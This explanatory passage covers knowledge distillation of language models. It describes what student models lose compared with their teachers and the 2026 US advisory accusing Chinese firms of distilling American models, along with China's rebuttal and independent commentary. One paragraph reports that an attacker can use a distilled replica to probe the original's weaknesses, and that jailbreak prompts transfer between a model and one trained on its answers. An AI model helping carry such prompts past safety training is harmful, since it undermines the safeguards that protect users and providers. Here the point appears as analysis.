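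Ordinary tests can miss gaps between a student model and its teacher. In *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, Wang (2026) calls distillation a "lossy projection" of the teacher and collects examples of students that match their teacher's score but lose its caution, its robustness or its knowledge of unusual cases. In one study of code models, up to 62 percent of the behaviour tested differed between student and teacher in ways that accuracy scores didn't show.

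Such losses matter most to an attacker who wants to use the replica to find the original's weaknesses. A copy made from text will probably lack weaknesses that only rare inputs expose, but it may well share more general ones. Mansurov and colleagues cite work by Angell and colleagues in which training one model on another's harmless answers made prompts that got past one model's safety training more likely to work on the other.

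### The dispute over Chinese models

On 8 September 2026, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, in breach of the American companies' terms of use. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' AI development and said the Chinese government probably knew about it.

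The agencies advised American companies to watch for suspicious accounts and patterns of use, share what they find, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. These three main recommendations did not include hiding logprobs, which would do little against someone who collects text.

China rejected the accusation the next day, and a foreign ministry spokesperson attributed the country's progress to "technological self-reliance" (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). The commerce ministry didn't deny that Chinese companies use distillation. It called the technique neutral and common, including among American companies, and accused Washington of a double standard (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times, 2026). Distillation isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's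 terms restrict using their models' outputs to build competitors.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether Chinese companies' distillation of American models is legitimate and how much of their progress it explains, and less about whether it happens. In a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, a US official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and reported that distillation can preserve selected skills in cheaper models but can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for computing power.

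The agencies infer the importance of distillation largely from its scale, which is weak evidence. Large models train on trillions of tokens, so a few billion from distillation could be a small part of the total. However, a model learns far more from a well-chosen answer than from an average web page. Some details are also doubtful. The advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic didn't release that model until the end of September 2025.

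Independent commentators mostly doubt the stronger claim. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that answers from leading models are a very good starting point for training a model to reason, but far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* puts Moonshot's use of Claude at more than 3.4 million exchanges and MiniMax's at more than 13 million, but predicts that DeepSeek's much smaller use will have a negligible effect on its next model.

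MiniMax's total is close to the minimum number of answers calculated earlier for recovering a 7-billion-parameter model, so the number of queries needed would not by itself stop a determined company.

There is also disagreement about whether distilled models must stay behind their teachers. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 said that they "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026) replied the next day, in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, that this was no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity skills of Z.AI's GLM 5.1. Both could be right about different cases, because a company can distil one skill from a rival and develop another itself. To find out how much distillation contributes, someone would have to train the same model with and without the American models' answers, which the Chinese companies are best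 placed to do.
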